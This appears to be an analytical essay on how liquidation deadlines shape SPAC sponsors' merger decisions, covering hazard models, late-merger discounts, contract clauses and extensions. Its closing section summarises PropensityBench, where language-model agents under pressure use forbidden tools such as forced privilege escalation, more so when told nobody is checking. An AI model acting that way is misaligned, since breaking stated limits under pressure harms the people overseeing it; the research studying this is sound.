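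Their sample may exaggerate the advantage of speed. A SPAC that listed in July 2020 could enter the sample only if it announced and completed a merger within a year, while one that listed in 2015 had the full two years. Quick deals therefore come disproportionately from the boom of 2020 and early 2021, when enthusiasm for SPACs peaked. Unless the researchers' controls fully account for the boom, some of its effect will look like an effect of speed.

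### A merger rate that climbs toward the deadline

Leal and colleagues assembled a much larger sample of 1,231 SPACs that listed between November 2009 and August 2024. By the end of that period, 625 had completed a merger, 402 had liquidated, 101 had announced a deal and 103 were still searching.

They first examined when SPACs merge, using a hazard function, which gives the rate at which an event happens among those that haven't yet experienced it. If 100 SPACs are searching in January and 10 of them find a merger, the hazard for that month is 10%. If 18 of the remaining 90 find one in February, it rises to 20%. The method also uses data from SPACs that liquidated or are still searching, since each shows that a SPAC can go that long without a merger.

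Leal and colleagues rescaled each SPAC's maximum life, including any extensions its terms allowed, to the same length. They then fitted a standard formula:

Hazard at time d = pγ(γd)^(p−1)

Here γ sets the overall level of the hazard and p sets its shape. The hazard is constant if p is 1, rises in a straight line if p is 2, and accelerates if p is above 2. The estimate of p was 2.113, with a standard error of 0.066, so the hazard slightly more than doubles between the halfway point and the deadline. The rise is well established, but the acceleration is less certain because the estimate is only 1.7 standard errors above 2.

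One would expect the deal rate to accelerate near the deadline if sponsors lowered their standards, but as Leal and colleagues acknowledge, it would also accelerate if sponsors kept the same standards and searched harder. It would accelerate even if shareholders ran the search themselves. The table uses the earlier example of a search with four chances left to show the share of targets that sponsors and shareholders would each accept.

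| Periods left | Sponsor accepts | Shareholders would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 26% |
| 3 | 38% | 31% |
| 2 | 50% | 38% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

The numbers in both columns rise at an increasing rate, although the sponsor's end much higher. Researchers have to look at how good the late deals were to tell whether the increase comes from harder work or lower standards.

### What counts as late

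Leal and colleagues used the fitted model to calculate each SPAC's hazard at the time of its merger and classed the top tenth as late. Besides time, the model accounts for the target's location, how many shareholders redeemed, how volatile the stock market was, and how many SPACs the sponsor had launched before. They consider this more rigorous than counting the days left, because it allows for other influences on when a SPAC merges.

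Some of those influences affect the hazard as much as time does, or more. In the model, a SPAC with a US target has 4.2 times the hazard of an otherwise identical one with a foreign target. A SPAC halfway through its life with a US target would therefore have nearly twice the hazard of one with a foreign target on its last day. Going from no redemptions to full redemptions multiplies the hazard by 2.2, about as much as going from the halfway point to the deadline.

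These effects may not be real. When Leal and colleagues looked only at completed mergers, the effect of a US target disappeared and the effect of redemptions reversed. They had probably recorded SPACs that didn't merge as having no US target, which would make US targets look like a cause of merging. So their "late" group mixes deals close to the deadline with deals that have other features the model links to merging.

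Selecting a group partly for high redemptions is a particular problem because shareholders redeem more when they dislike a deal, so the group will tend to contain worse deals, whatever their timing. The regressions on returns control for redemptions, but this removes the problem only if the control captures their full effect.

With that definition, late mergers had lower announcement returns over all three periods that Leal and colleagues measured:

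| Days around the announcement | Average return, all mergers | Late mergers compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +5.0% | 4.0 points lower |
| 7 | +5.2% | 5.4 points lower |
| 21 | +5.2% | 8.1 points lower |

All three differences are statistically significant. Leal and colleagues also describe the discount as 8–11% in their introduction, but these estimates support a range of 4% to 8%. At three days, a typical late SPAC's shares were still up about 1%, so investors reacted less favorably to late deals but did not treat them as bad news.

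### Six clauses in the prospectus

Leal and colleagues then asked whether a sponsor's contract could prevent the damage. They recorded six clauses from the IPO prospectuses of the SPACs that merged. Each clause either ties the sponsor more closely to the merged company or affects the warrants' value. The last column shows how much more each clause raised three-day announcement returns for late mergers than for others.

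| Clause | What it does | Share of merged SPACs | Extra effect for late mergers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant lockup | Stops holders from exercising warrants for a time after the merger, usually 30 days | 85% | +6.3 points |
| Sponsor share lockup | Stops the sponsor from selling its shares for at least a year, often with an exception if the price rises enough | 78% | +0.1 |
| Earnout forfeiture | Takes some of the sponsor's shares away if the merged company misses its targets | 4% | +3.9 |
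| Warrant exercise price change | Lowers the warrants' exercise price if the SPAC issues many new shares cheaply, typically below $9.20 | 65% | +2.1 |
| Make-whole provision | Lets the company force holders to swap warrants for a set number of shares when the price is between $10 and $18 | 34% | +1.0 |
| Forward purchase agreement | Commits the sponsor to buy a set number of new shares at $10 when the merger closes | 14% | +4.2 |

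None of these effects is statistically significant. Some of the estimates are sizable but very imprecise. The standard error for the warrant lockup, for example, is 4.0 points.

The number of clauses did make a significant difference. With no clauses, a late merger's three-day return was 10.9 points below that of an earlier merger. Each additional clause narrowed the gap by 2.2 points, so it would be 4.3 points with three clauses and disappear with five. Few SPACs are near either end of that range, since most have the two lockups and the average is slightly under three clauses.

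The merged companies' profits followed a similar pattern. Late mergers with no clauses had a first-year return on assets (annual profit as a share of total assets) 67 percentage points lower than earlier mergers, and each clause offset about 19 points of that. Leal and colleagues' abstract gives 19% as the shortfall of late mergers without clauses, but in the regressions 19 points is the improvement per clause. The first-year estimates are only marginally significant, but the second-year estimates are stronger. Heavy redemptions may also distort return on assets, because they leave the company with fewer assets, so the same loss is a larger share of them.

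### Why the forward purchase agreement might matter

Two pairs of clauses had significant effects on late mergers' three-day returns. A forward purchase agreement combined with an exercise price change clause raised returns by 8.1 points more for late mergers than for others, and one combined with a make-whole provision raised them by 7.5 points more. With all three clauses, the difference was 9.5 points, more than enough to cancel the late-merger discount. This difference grew to 11.0 points over seven days but was no longer significant over 21 days.

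The forward purchase agreement plausibly matters because it gives the sponsor something to lose. Suppose the sponsor of the imaginary $100 million SPAC, with its 2.5 million promote shares, has also agreed to buy F million new shares at $10 each. If the merged company's shares will be worth less than $10, the sponsor loses money on each share it buys, and that loss may outweigh its promote. The lowest share price at which it would still choose the merger is:

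Lowest price = $10 × F ÷ (2.5 + F)

| Shares the sponsor must buy | Cost | Lowest price at which it prefers a merger |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Any price above zero |
| 1 million | $10 million | $2.86 |
| 2.5 million | $25 million | $5.00 |
| 5 million | $50 million | $6.67 |

Even the largest commitment leaves the sponsor willing to close some deals that shareholders should refuse, but it rules out the worst ones. The deterrent is weaker if someone else, such as another fund the sponsor runs, puts up the money.

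The warrant clauses would work by changing the incentives of investors who bought at the IPO, whose warrants give them a reason to support even a bad deal. Leal and colleagues argue that limiting what the warrants can be worth makes these investors care more about the share price. The make-whole provision fits that argument, but the exercise price change clause is harder to explain, because lowering the exercise price makes a warrant more valuable. Leal and colleagues suggest that this clause discourages sponsors from issuing cheap shares to fund a bad deal, and that it lowers the share price at which the company can call in the warrants. In a brief search of completed deals, they found none that had triggered the clause.

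In theory, it makes sense that the clauses mattered only for late mergers. A sponsor with a year left already turns down bad targets, so a clause that penalizes bad deals rarely changes its decision. For a sponsor with a month left, the clause may be the only reason to prefer liquidation to a bad merger.

### A handful of deals

The evidence for particular combinations is thin. The regressions cover about 397 mergers, so roughly 40 would be late. If late SPACs had forward purchase agreements at the usual rate, only about six of the 40 would have one, and fewer would also have both warrant clauses. One or two unusually popular mergers could account for much of the effect.

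Leal and colleagues also tested every feasible combination of two or three clauses. Five of the 20 trios had significant effects, and all five included a forward purchase agreement. But these trios largely reuse the same deals. For instance, a forward purchase agreement with a make-whole provision has an estimated effect of 7.5 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Adding either lockup leaves both numbers unchanged, presumably because the same few late SPACs had all of these clauses. The five results therefore amount to perhaps two or three separate findings, picked from many tests.

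Feng, Nohel and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about which terms help. In *The Incentives of SPAC Sponsors*, they built a model of how sponsors, targets and shareholders behave and fitted it to data on completed mergers. In their simulations, tying an extra 10% of the promote to the later share price raised shareholders' returns by 1.8 points, but issuing 10% fewer warrants raised them by only 0.28. Warrants dilute shareholders only when the company does well, so cutting them does little about bad deals.

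Leal and colleagues found no significant effect from earnout forfeitures, which are close to what Feng, Nohel and colleagues recommend. But only 4% of the SPACs they studied had such a forfeiture in the prospectus, so they had little chance of detecting an effect. The two studies agree more than they seem to, since an earnout and a forward purchase agreement both make the sponsor's reward depend more on the company's value.

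### Do weaker sponsors finish later?

Good sponsors may find good targets quickly, leaving weaker sponsors still searching as the deadline approaches. Late deals would then be worse on average even if the deadline did not change anyone's standards. *Performance persistence of repeat SPAC sponsors* notes that some sponsors may see better deals because of their networks, and that such advantages may last from one SPAC to the next. Leal and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues' finding that sponsors with better connections in private equity find targets faster.

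Sponsors also seem to differ in how much they care about shareholders. Feng, Nohel and colleagues estimated that shareholders' expected returns are 19 percentage points lower in the fifth of deals with the most severe conflicts of interest than in the fifth with the mildest. If the worst fifth made up 40% of late deals, the best fifth made up none, and the others made up their usual share, late deals would return 3.8 points less than average even if the deadline changed no one's behavior. Expected returns are not the same as announcement returns, but the comparison shows that a moderate difference in which sponsors finish late could produce a discount of the size that Leal and colleagues found.

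None of the three studies rules this out. The most convincing test would compare early and late deals by the same sponsor, but most sponsors have launched only one SPAC. Leal and colleagues' definition of late makes the explanation slightly less likely. Their model predicts that experienced sponsors will make deals sooner, so a deal by an experienced sponsor is more likely to count as late. But the paper's regressions on returns don't control for the sponsor's track record.

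### Bad markets and foreign targets

Many SPACs that listed early in 2021 approached their deadlines in 2022 and 2023, after the boom had ended. A simple comparison of early and late mergers would therefore also compare good markets with bad ones. Leal and colleagues deal with this fairly well by comparing mergers within the same year, allowing for differences between industries, and adjusting returns for market-wide movements. This rules out a year-long slump as the explanation, but not a mid-year change in investors' mood.

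Dimitrova's comparison with companies that listed in the same year also removes market-wide movements, because both groups' returns cover the same four years, but it can't remove the financial crisis's effect on the choice of targets. A sponsor who listed in late 2007 and took two years to complete a merger was choosing among private companies in mid-2009, when there may have been few good ones.

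Some targets also take longer to find and are harder to judge. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When SPACs Go Overseas* notes that differences in accounting standards and regulation make foreign companies hard to value. Leal and colleagues cite evidence that SPACs take longer to find foreign targets, and they control for whether the target is American. But a complicated US company could cause the same delay and doubts among investors.

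### The deals that never closed

The main results all come from completed mergers, and the missing deals could bias them in either direction. Shareholders and targets may block some of the worst late deals, which would make the remaining ones look better. In Dimitrova's sample, sponsors announced completed deals an average of 389 days after listing and failed deals an average of 464 days after listing. On the other hand, a sponsor who would rather lose $3.5 million than close a bad merger leaves the sample by liquidating. The remaining late mergers would then come disproportionately from less scrupulous sponsors and would exaggerate how far a typical sponsor's standards fall.

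Leaving out deals that were announced but never completed affected the results of two studies. When Dimitrova added withdrawn deals to her analysis of announcement returns, the estimated effects of timing fell by about half and became only marginally significant. When Kiesel and colleagues included SPACs that announced a merger but later liquidated, the average announcement return fell from 7.4% to 6.4%. Leal and colleagues include liquidated SPACs when they estimate the merger rate but not when they compare returns.

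The same problem affects Leal and colleagues' comparison of contracts. Among completed mergers, the hazard rose about fivefold from the halfway point to the deadline for SPACs with two or fewer clauses, and threefold for those with more. They interpret this as a last-ditch effort by sponsors with fewer clauses to find a partner. But a sample of only merged SPACs will always show a steep rise near the end, because every SPAC still searching then is certain to merge. The difference between the groups may still be real, but it also depends on how many SPACs with each kind of contract liquidated and so dropped out of the sample.

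### A share price that can't fall far

Announcement returns can also understate how bad a deal is. Before the merger, SPAC shareholders can redeem their shares for about $10 each, so the price rarely falls far below that, however poor the target.

Suppose a SPAC's shares trade at $10 and investors learn the true value of its merger as soon as it is announced. If the shares will be worth $15 after the merger, the price jumps by 50%. If they will be worth $9 or $3, the price stays near $10 because shareholders can redeem their shares for cash. The announcement return would be about zero whether the deal was slightly disappointing or disastrous.

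A late-merger discount of 4 points could therefore mean that late deals are less often exciting, rather than more often terrible. It could also understate the harm to shareholders who stay in, because the price can't reflect how bad the worst deals are. A speculative target with a small chance of great success can raise the price even if most shareholders would do better to redeem, so a sponsor who chose a dull but sound company late in the SPAC's life might get a weaker price reaction.

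Long-run returns avoid this problem because the right to redeem ends with the merger. Dimitrova's four-year returns and the longer-term results of Kiesel and colleagues both suggest that late deals are worse, which makes it less likely that excitement alone explains the discount. But Dimitrova's estimate rests on 67 deals, and long-run returns also reflect events unrelated to the sponsor's choice.

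### Sponsors choose their own clauses

Sponsors agree to the clauses before the IPO, when they can't yet have a target, so they aren't adding stricter terms after finding a good company. But a sponsor who expects to find one may still be more willing to promise to buy shares at $10, and only a sponsor with money or wealthy backers can credibly make that promise.

Leal and colleagues did not find higher announcement returns for early mergers by sponsors with forward purchase agreements. This is their best evidence that the clauses themselves matter, because if these sponsors were simply better, their early mergers should also have had higher returns. The result doesn't rule out an effect of wealth near the deadline. Wealthy sponsors may be under less pressure then because they can afford to lose what they have spent, and they might have kept their standards without any clause.

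The agreement also brings cash into the merger. Late deals with heavy redemptions are the most likely to run short of cash, so investors may welcome a guaranteed $25 million because it makes the merger more likely to close and leaves the company with more to spend. Investors would then react better to late SPACs with forward purchase agreements even if their sponsors had the same standards as other sponsors. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare forward purchases by sponsors with equally large commitments from outside investors, which would supply the same cash without putting the sponsor's money at risk.

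### Worse than early deals, or worse than cash?

Shareholders would also accept worse deals as time ran out, so even a perfect estimate of the late-merger discount would not by itself show that sponsors had acted against them. A merger worth less than the cash in trust is a clearer sign of a conflict.

Dimitrova's count of 43 deals whose shares traded below trust value comes close to measuring whether late mergers were worth less than liquidation, but she doesn't report how many of the 43 were late. Kiesel et al. and Leal et al. compare late mergers with earlier ones, not with the cash in trust. The evidence that late mergers are somewhat worse is fairly consistent across two decades and several measures. There is much weaker evidence that the deadline caused sponsors to close deals they knew were worth less than liquidation, although their pay gives them a strong incentive to do so.

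## What happened when SPACs extended their deadline or returned the money

A sponsor that reaches its deadline without a good merger can ask shareholders for more time or return their cash instead of closing a bad one. The boom of 2020 and 2021 produced 861 SPACs, and market records now show what most of them did. Many reached their deadlines in 2022 and 2023, when investors had largely lost interest in SPAC mergers.

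### The SPACs that listed in 2021

In June 2022, Karageorge, Huffman and Lee counted about 590 SPACs still looking for a target and warned that approaching deadlines might lead to hasty deals (*Latest SPAC Trends Point To Risk Of Negative Outcomes*). Only one SPAC liquidated in 2021, but more than 300 did over the next two years.

The merger counts and redemption rates below come from Ritter (2026), *Special Purpose Acquisition Company (SPAC) IPOs*. The redemption rates are yearly averages of his quarterly figures. The liquidation counts come from Karageorge and colleagues for 2021, Gahng and colleagues for 2022, SPACInsider's *Full-Year 2023 SPAC Review* for 2023, and Marvin (2025), *Full-Year 2024 SPAC Review*, for 2024.

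| Year | Mergers | Liquidations | Average share of public stock redeemed in mergers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 199 | 1 | 45% |
| 2022 | 102 | 141 | 85% |
| 2023 | 98 | 193 | 94% |
| 2024 | 73 | 58 | 95% |

Of the 613 SPACs that listed in 2021, about half had chosen to liquidate by the end of 2024:

| SPACs listed in 2021 | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidated or liquidating | 266 | 314 |
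| Merged | 175 | 227 |
| Still open | 172 | 72 |

The 172 SPACs still open at the end of 2023 were all at least about two years old, so nearly all must have extended their deadlines. During 2024, 52 merged, 48 liquidated and 72 stayed open. Extensions therefore gave sponsors a real second chance, but about as many ended in a delayed liquidation as in a merger.

In January 2023, Gahng and colleagues predicted that about 80% of the 530 SPACs then open would liquidate. Over the next two years, about 250 SPACs liquidated and 170 merged, and 112 that had listed between 2020 and 2022 were still open. Even if all 112 had liquidated, the share would have been only about 68%.

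According to Boardroom Alpha's *SPAC Statistics*, 733 of the 1,297 SPACs that had listed at least three years before May 2026 had merged by that month, 483 had liquidated and 81 were still active. About two thirds of them date from the boom. The rest include older SPACs, which liquidated less often.

### How an extension works

A SPAC's charter sets its deadline, so the sponsor usually needs a shareholder vote to move it. Shareholders may also have to approve a change to the trust agreement. *BZAI PRE14A*, a proxy statement, asked one SPAC's shareholders to vote on both changes, and neither would take effect unless both passed.

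Shareholders can also redeem at each vote. Those who stay in can redeem later, when the sponsor proposes a merger or when the new deadline passes. To persuade them to wait, the sponsor often pays money into the trust. CULS's *SPAC to Basics IV* puts the typical payment at about 3.3 cents per share per month, or roughly 4% a year on top of the interest the trust earns.

Sponsors sometimes give up some of their own shares as well. *Are SPAC Extension Terms Improving* (2023), a note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes sponsors who paid heavily in cash or shares and still lost much of the trust to redemptions. By August 2023, some sponsors were paying less and keeping more of the money in the trust, which the firm attributed to higher interest rates.

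The table applies the 3.3-cent payment to the imaginary $100 million SPAC from earlier, with the same promote, warrants and deferred fee.

| Public shares left | Cash in trust | Promote as a share of all stock | Net cash per share | Sponsor's monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 million | 20% | $7.32 | $330,000 |
| 50% | $50 million | 33% | $5.53 | $165,000 |
| 20% | $20 million | 56% | $2.56 | $66,000 |
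| 10% | $10 million | 71% | $0.43 | $33,000 |

Redemptions make a SPAC much less useful to a target that needs cash, but they also make it cheaper for the sponsor to extend the deadline. In 2026, PHP Ventures Acquisition extended its deadline by depositing $957.30.

The cash left in trust after an extension varies widely. SPAC Research's *News From the Past Week* (2024) lists three extensions. The first left about 43% of the public shares outstanding and $83 million in trust, the second about 22% and $37 million, and the third less than 1% and $4 million. Only the sponsor in the first case was paying anything into the trust. Marvin found that after several extension votes, old SPACs usually reached the merger vote with $10 million or less, or with at least 90% of their shares redeemed.

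Some sponsors try to limit redemptions. In December 2022, two SPACs postponed their extension votes by six days so they could ask shareholders to reverse their redemptions (Haddad, 2022). Others make deals with particular investors, who agree not to redeem. *MOBX PRE14A* (2023), the proxy statement of a SPAC already on its second extension, allowed for more of these agreements.

### Automatic extensions and the three-year limit

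Some SPACs can extend their deadline without a shareholder vote, which SPACInsider's *Glossary* calls an automatic extension. Gahng and colleagues describe the typical SPAC as having an option to extend by up to three months. Because the original terms already allow the extra time, shareholders generally get no new chance to redeem their shares, and the money stays in the trust.

A single vote can also approve a series of short extensions. The *BZAI PRE14A* proposal covered twelve one-month extensions. Under terms like these, the sponsor usually decides each month whether to pay for another month. In August 2026, Quetta Acquisition paid $60,000 for one more month, according to Boardroom Alpha (2026).

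Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange limit a SPAC to 36 months on the exchange. Around the start of 2024, SPACInsider noted that the exchanges usually allowed a short grace period to a SPAC that was close to completing a merger. The slowest SPAC to complete one had taken 43.6 months. Since October 2024, Nasdaq has suspended trading as soon as it issues a delisting notice for missing the limit, instead of letting the shares trade during an appeal.

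Delisting doesn't force a SPAC to liquidate, because its shares can trade over the counter and its shareholders can keep extending the deadline in its charter. Dozens of SPACs have continued past the limit this way. But a SPAC without a listing has less to offer a private company that wants to go public.

### Two failed deals and one late success

Gahng, Ritter and Zhang describe three SPACs in detail in their *Internet Appendix for "SPACs"* (2023). The last column estimates what each sponsor's promote would have been worth at $10 a share, assuming the usual 20%.

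| SPAC | Raised | Original deadline | Extensions | Outcome | Promote at $10 a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro Merger | $149.5 million | 18 months | 1 | Liquidated after 21 months | $37 million |
| Barington/Hilco | $42.9 million | 18 months | 6 | Liquidated after almost 45 months | $11 million |
| Social Capital Hedosophia | $690 million | 24 months | 1 | Merged after 25 months | $173 million |

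Allegro agreed to merge with the restaurant chain TGI Fridays in November 2019, about two months before its original deadline. The deal required Allegro to deliver at least $30 million in cash and take on $350 million of net debt. On March 31, 2020, with Covid-19 spreading, the two companies canceled the deal, citing the state of the market and unmet closing conditions. Allegro returned its shareholders' cash, with interest, in early April.

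The sponsor of the SPAC that cancelled its merger with TGI Fridays lost the promote and whatever it had invested, which would be about $5 million at the average rate of 3.5%. But this is weak evidence of restraint, because TGI Fridays also agreed to cancel and the sponsor couldn't have completed the merger alone.

Barington/Hilco's sponsor seems to have had more choice. The SPAC announced its first deal, with the gaming platform Oomba, nine months after its original deadline. It ended that deal in November 2017 because Oomba hadn't delivered audited accounts, among other failures. Three months later, it signed a letter of intent to merge with the restaurant chain Papa Gino's. Those talks ended in April 2018 because the two sides couldn't agree on a revised price, and the SPAC liquidated six months later.

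In the simplest version of the search model, a sponsor with no time left accepts any target. Barington/Hilco's sponsor gave up a deal because of the price more than three years into its search. But it may still have hoped to find a third target, and it had less to gain from closing because the SPAC was very small.

Social Capital Hedosophia announced its merger with the spaceflight company Virgin Galactic about 22 months after listing, too late to close the deal before its deadline. Shareholders redeemed 5.5% of the shares when they voted on a three-month extension, and another 17.5% at the merger. Chamath Palihapitiya, the founder of one of its two sponsors, bought 10 million new shares for $100 million.

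That purchase gave him something to lose. Even if he had owned the whole promote, he would have needed a share price above $3.67 to profit on the promote and the new shares combined. The two sponsors shared the promote, so his actual break-even price was higher. This late deal did well at first. The shares rose 55% in the first year, compared with 14% for the market, and by then the promote was worth about $315 million.

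### Reputation and the next SPAC

Social Capital Hedosophia needed its extension only to finish a deal. Digital World Acquisition Corp had to extend its deadline more than once before it merged with Trump Media, Donald Trump's social media company, in 2024. Boardroom Alpha's *SPAC Daily* (2022) reports that Digital World struggled to get enough votes for an extension to September 2023. It then asked for more time in a 2023 proxy statement, *DJT DEF14A*, which put its trust at $307.6 million.

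Digital World kept its money because its shares traded well above their redemption value, so shareholders would have lost money by redeeming. Its sponsor also had a strong reason to keep going, since a standard promote would have been about 7 million shares, or $70 million at $10 each. Few SPACs have a target with so many enthusiastic small investors.

In November 2022, when more than 30 SPACs had scheduled votes to liquidate early, Boardroom Alpha named three SPACs from the Gores Group, a private equity firm, among those returning their money. Gores gave up its promote on all three, but it raised nearly $360 million for another SPAC in May 2025, according to *SPACs are back* (Beltran, 2025). It had a further SPAC trading by August 2026. A lawyer quoted by Beltran expected many investors who got their money back to consider another SPAC with a seasoned sponsor.

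A firm that plans to launch more SPACs may therefore value its reputation more than the promote from one deal. Gahng and colleagues doubt that reputation restrains sponsors much, because investors who buy at the IPO can redeem their shares and so have little reason to care about a sponsor's record. Digital World's former chief executive, Eric Swider, was still able to raise money after its deal closed, and his next SPAC raised $241.5 million in 2025. Sponsors also had another reason to liquidate before the end of 2022, because a 1% US tax on share buybacks was due to start in January and might have applied to redemptions.

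These cases can't show how often sponsors put shareholders first. They are among the best-documented SPACs, not a random sample, and the explanations come from the companies' own filings. Outsiders rarely learn which targets a sponsor turned down, so they usually can't tell whether a sponsor that returned the money refused a bad merger or failed to find any company willing to merge.

The same doubt applies to the 314 liquidations among the SPACs of 2021. But they do show that sponsors often fail to close a deal despite a strong incentive to, especially when hundreds of SPACs are looking for targets at once and shareholders are redeeming nearly all their shares.

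### More time, but less cash

In the earlier example, a sponsor choosing among four targets had higher standards when it had more time. An extension should have the same effect if it brings new targets and leaves the SPAC as attractive as before.

A one-month extension may be too short to find even one new target, and the sponsor faces another deadline when it ends. Shareholders who redeem their shares also take out much of the cash that would attract a good company. SPACInsider's *Extending Completion Deadlines is a Terrible Trend for SPACs* argues that each extension makes a good acquisition less likely. Waiting also costs the sponsor more in running costs and payments into the trust, which gives it a reason to accept a worse target sooner.

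A short extension while a sponsor is still looking for a target mostly postpones the pressure to make a deal. A long extension that keeps most of the cash could relieve that pressure, but sponsors seldom got one in 2023 and 2024.

Extending to finish an agreed merger is different from extending to look for one, because the sponsor has already chosen its target. At the end of 2023, 96% of SPACs with an announced deal had extended their deadlines, compared with 79% of those still searching. But agreed deals often fell through. Sponsors and targets canceled 70 mergers in 2023, and about half of those SPACs liquidated. By the end of the year, 12 of the others had announced a new deal and 22 were searching again.

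Average returns don't show whether extensions made mergers worse. SPACs that merged in the last quarter of 2024 took an average of 35.4 months to do so, compared with 11.7 months for those that merged at the end of 2021. Ritter found that companies that merged in 2024 had fallen an average of 62% below $10 a share by the end of that year. But companies that merged in 2021, mostly without long delays, lost 64% in their first year. Both groups did so badly that it would be hard to detect a separate effect of extensions, such as the late-merger discount that Leal and colleagues found.

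### Who the right to redeem protects

Redemption works well for investors who use it. Among the 458 SPACs from 2010 to 2020 that Gahng and colleagues studied, even the worst returned 0.51% a year to investors who bought at the IPO and sold or redeemed before the merger. Waiting through extensions needn't cost investors much. In December 2024, shares in three old SPACs had redemption values between $11.39 and $11.97, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Daily SPAC Update* (2024).

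But the protection covers only the money in trust. In early 2021, many SPACs without a merger partner traded well above $10, and anyone who paid $12 could get back only about $10.

Shareholders who keep their shares through the merger bear the dilution, and their risk is greatest when most others redeem. When Gahng and colleagues split 153 mergers completed by March 2021 in half by redemption rate, shareholders had redeemed an average of 2% of the shares in one half and 73% in the other. In a separate analysis, first-year returns were about 32 percentage points lower for a merger with 95% redemptions than for one with 5%, after adjusting for other differences. A small investor who doesn't follow redemptions could easily end up holding shares in a merger where most others have redeemed.

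Heavy redemptions also hurt sponsors, who gave up an average of 25% of the promote in the high-redemption half, compared with 9% in the other. But in a larger sample that ran to September 2021, sponsors of high-redemption mergers still had a median gain of at least $7 million after a year, on a typical investment of about $7 million. Even when most shareholders redeemed, merging was usually much better for the sponsor than liquidating.

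Shareholders who redeem have little reason to vote against such mergers, and Rodrigues and Stegemoller (2023) call their votes in favor a form of "empty voting". Before 2010, shareholders had to vote against a merger to redeem, and in one sample of SPACs that listed from 2003 to 2008, 26% liquidated. SPACs later dropped that condition, and 15% of those that listed between 2010 and May 2018 liquidated. Other terms also changed, but the drop is what one would expect if investors stopped blocking mergers when they didn't want to own shares in the merged company.

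## Experiments on AI agents under time limits and other pressure

An AI agent is much easier to study than a SPAC sponsor, because a researcher can run it on the same task hundreds of times, change only how much time it has left, and read a record of every step. Few experiments have varied time alone in this way. Most put agents under broader kinds of pressure and count how often they break a rule, whereas the finance studies tested whether fund managers and sponsors took bigger gambles or lowered their standards.

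Four behaviors are easy to confuse:

| Behavior | In finance | In an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Taking more variance | A trailing fund manager makes larger bets | A trading agent doubles its stakes in the last hour of a contest |
| Accepting worse results | A sponsor merges with a poor company | A coding agent hands in a program that fails some tests, and says so |
| Breaking a rule | A manager secretly exceeds the fund's limits | An agent uses a tool that its instructions forbid |
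| Giving up | A sponsor returns the cash early | An agent reports that it can't finish the task |

Evidence for one of these behaviors isn't evidence for another. An agent that admits it has failed may be doing what its user wants, and a deadline that makes agents give up sooner could reduce rule-breaking.

### A safe tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 5,874 simulated tasks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI copying itself or extending its control). In each task, the agent has two simulated tools, one safe and one forbidden. Its instructions explain that either would do the job and warn it about the harm the forbidden one would cause. One forbidden tool, for instance, gives the agent access to system logs by forcibly raising its own privileges.

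The safe tool always returns an error, with a note that the underlying system caused it rather than anything the agent did. The agent therefore can't finish the task without breaking a rule.

The agent first gets 12 turns with no added pressure. It then receives up to 12 messages urging it to finish, with 12 more turns after each. The messages grow more severe and come from increasingly senior people. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent's future, offers of power, or hints that nobody is checking. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or has had 156 turns.

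The table shows the share of runs in which each model used the forbidden tool.

| Model | No pressure | All six kinds of pressure | Time pressure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 20.1% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
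| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 67.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% |

Time pressure had about the same effect as the other kinds, whose averages ranged from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for money. The time-pressure results don't isolate the effect of a deadline. As the stated deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour, the messages also described larger losses from delay, used more urgent language, offered extra resources and threatened closer monitoring. The deadline was also only stated in a message, and the agent got the same number of turns whatever the message said.

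The models seemed to know the rule, since they answered "no" over 99% of the time when Sehwag and colleagues asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool. But many relied heavily on the tool's name when deciding whether to use it. Giving it a harmless-sounding name raised the average rate of use from 46.9% to 64.2%, and o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the warnings about the tool's effects stayed the same.

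### Pressure or repeated failure?

The jump from 18.6% to 46.9% overstates the effect of the messages. The first figure covers 12 turns and the second covers up to 156, and a single use of the forbidden tool at any point counts. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of using the tool in each round of 12 turns, regardless of the messages. The chance that it uses the tool at least once in 13 rounds is 49%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 4.7% to 46.1%, close to the figures in this example.

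Among GPT-4o runs that had not yet broken the rule, the share that broke it per round rose from about 4% before any message to about 11% after the first one. It then stayed between roughly 2% and 6%, with no steady rise toward the end. The first message seems to have mattered, although the safe tool had also been failing for 12 turns by then.

If agents behaved like SPAC sponsors, their violation rate should have climbed as the pressure peaked, much as the merger rate climbs toward the liquidation deadline. On average across the models, 58% of the eventual violations occurred by the end of the round after the first and mildest message, and the last six messages added only 11%. The late share is low partly because the runs most prone to violations had already ended. The breakdown also combines all six kinds of pressure, so it could hide a late rise under time pressure alone. A fairer test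 would give a second group of agents the same failing tool and the same 156 turns, but with neutral messages instead of threatening ones.

The agents could also give up by declaring that they couldn't finish the task safely. They did so at 20.4% of the pressure levels on average, ranging from 5.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 52.1% for GPT-4o. Giving up triggered the next message instead of ending the run, so an agent that correctly stopped would face the same demand up to 12 more times. Even GPT-4o, which gave up most often, broke the rule in nearly half its runs.

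### A no-flight rule and a 9 a.m. arrival

Jiang and Tang (2026) argue in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* that pressure can build up as an agent discovers, step by step, that it can't reach its goal within the rules, even without threatening messages.

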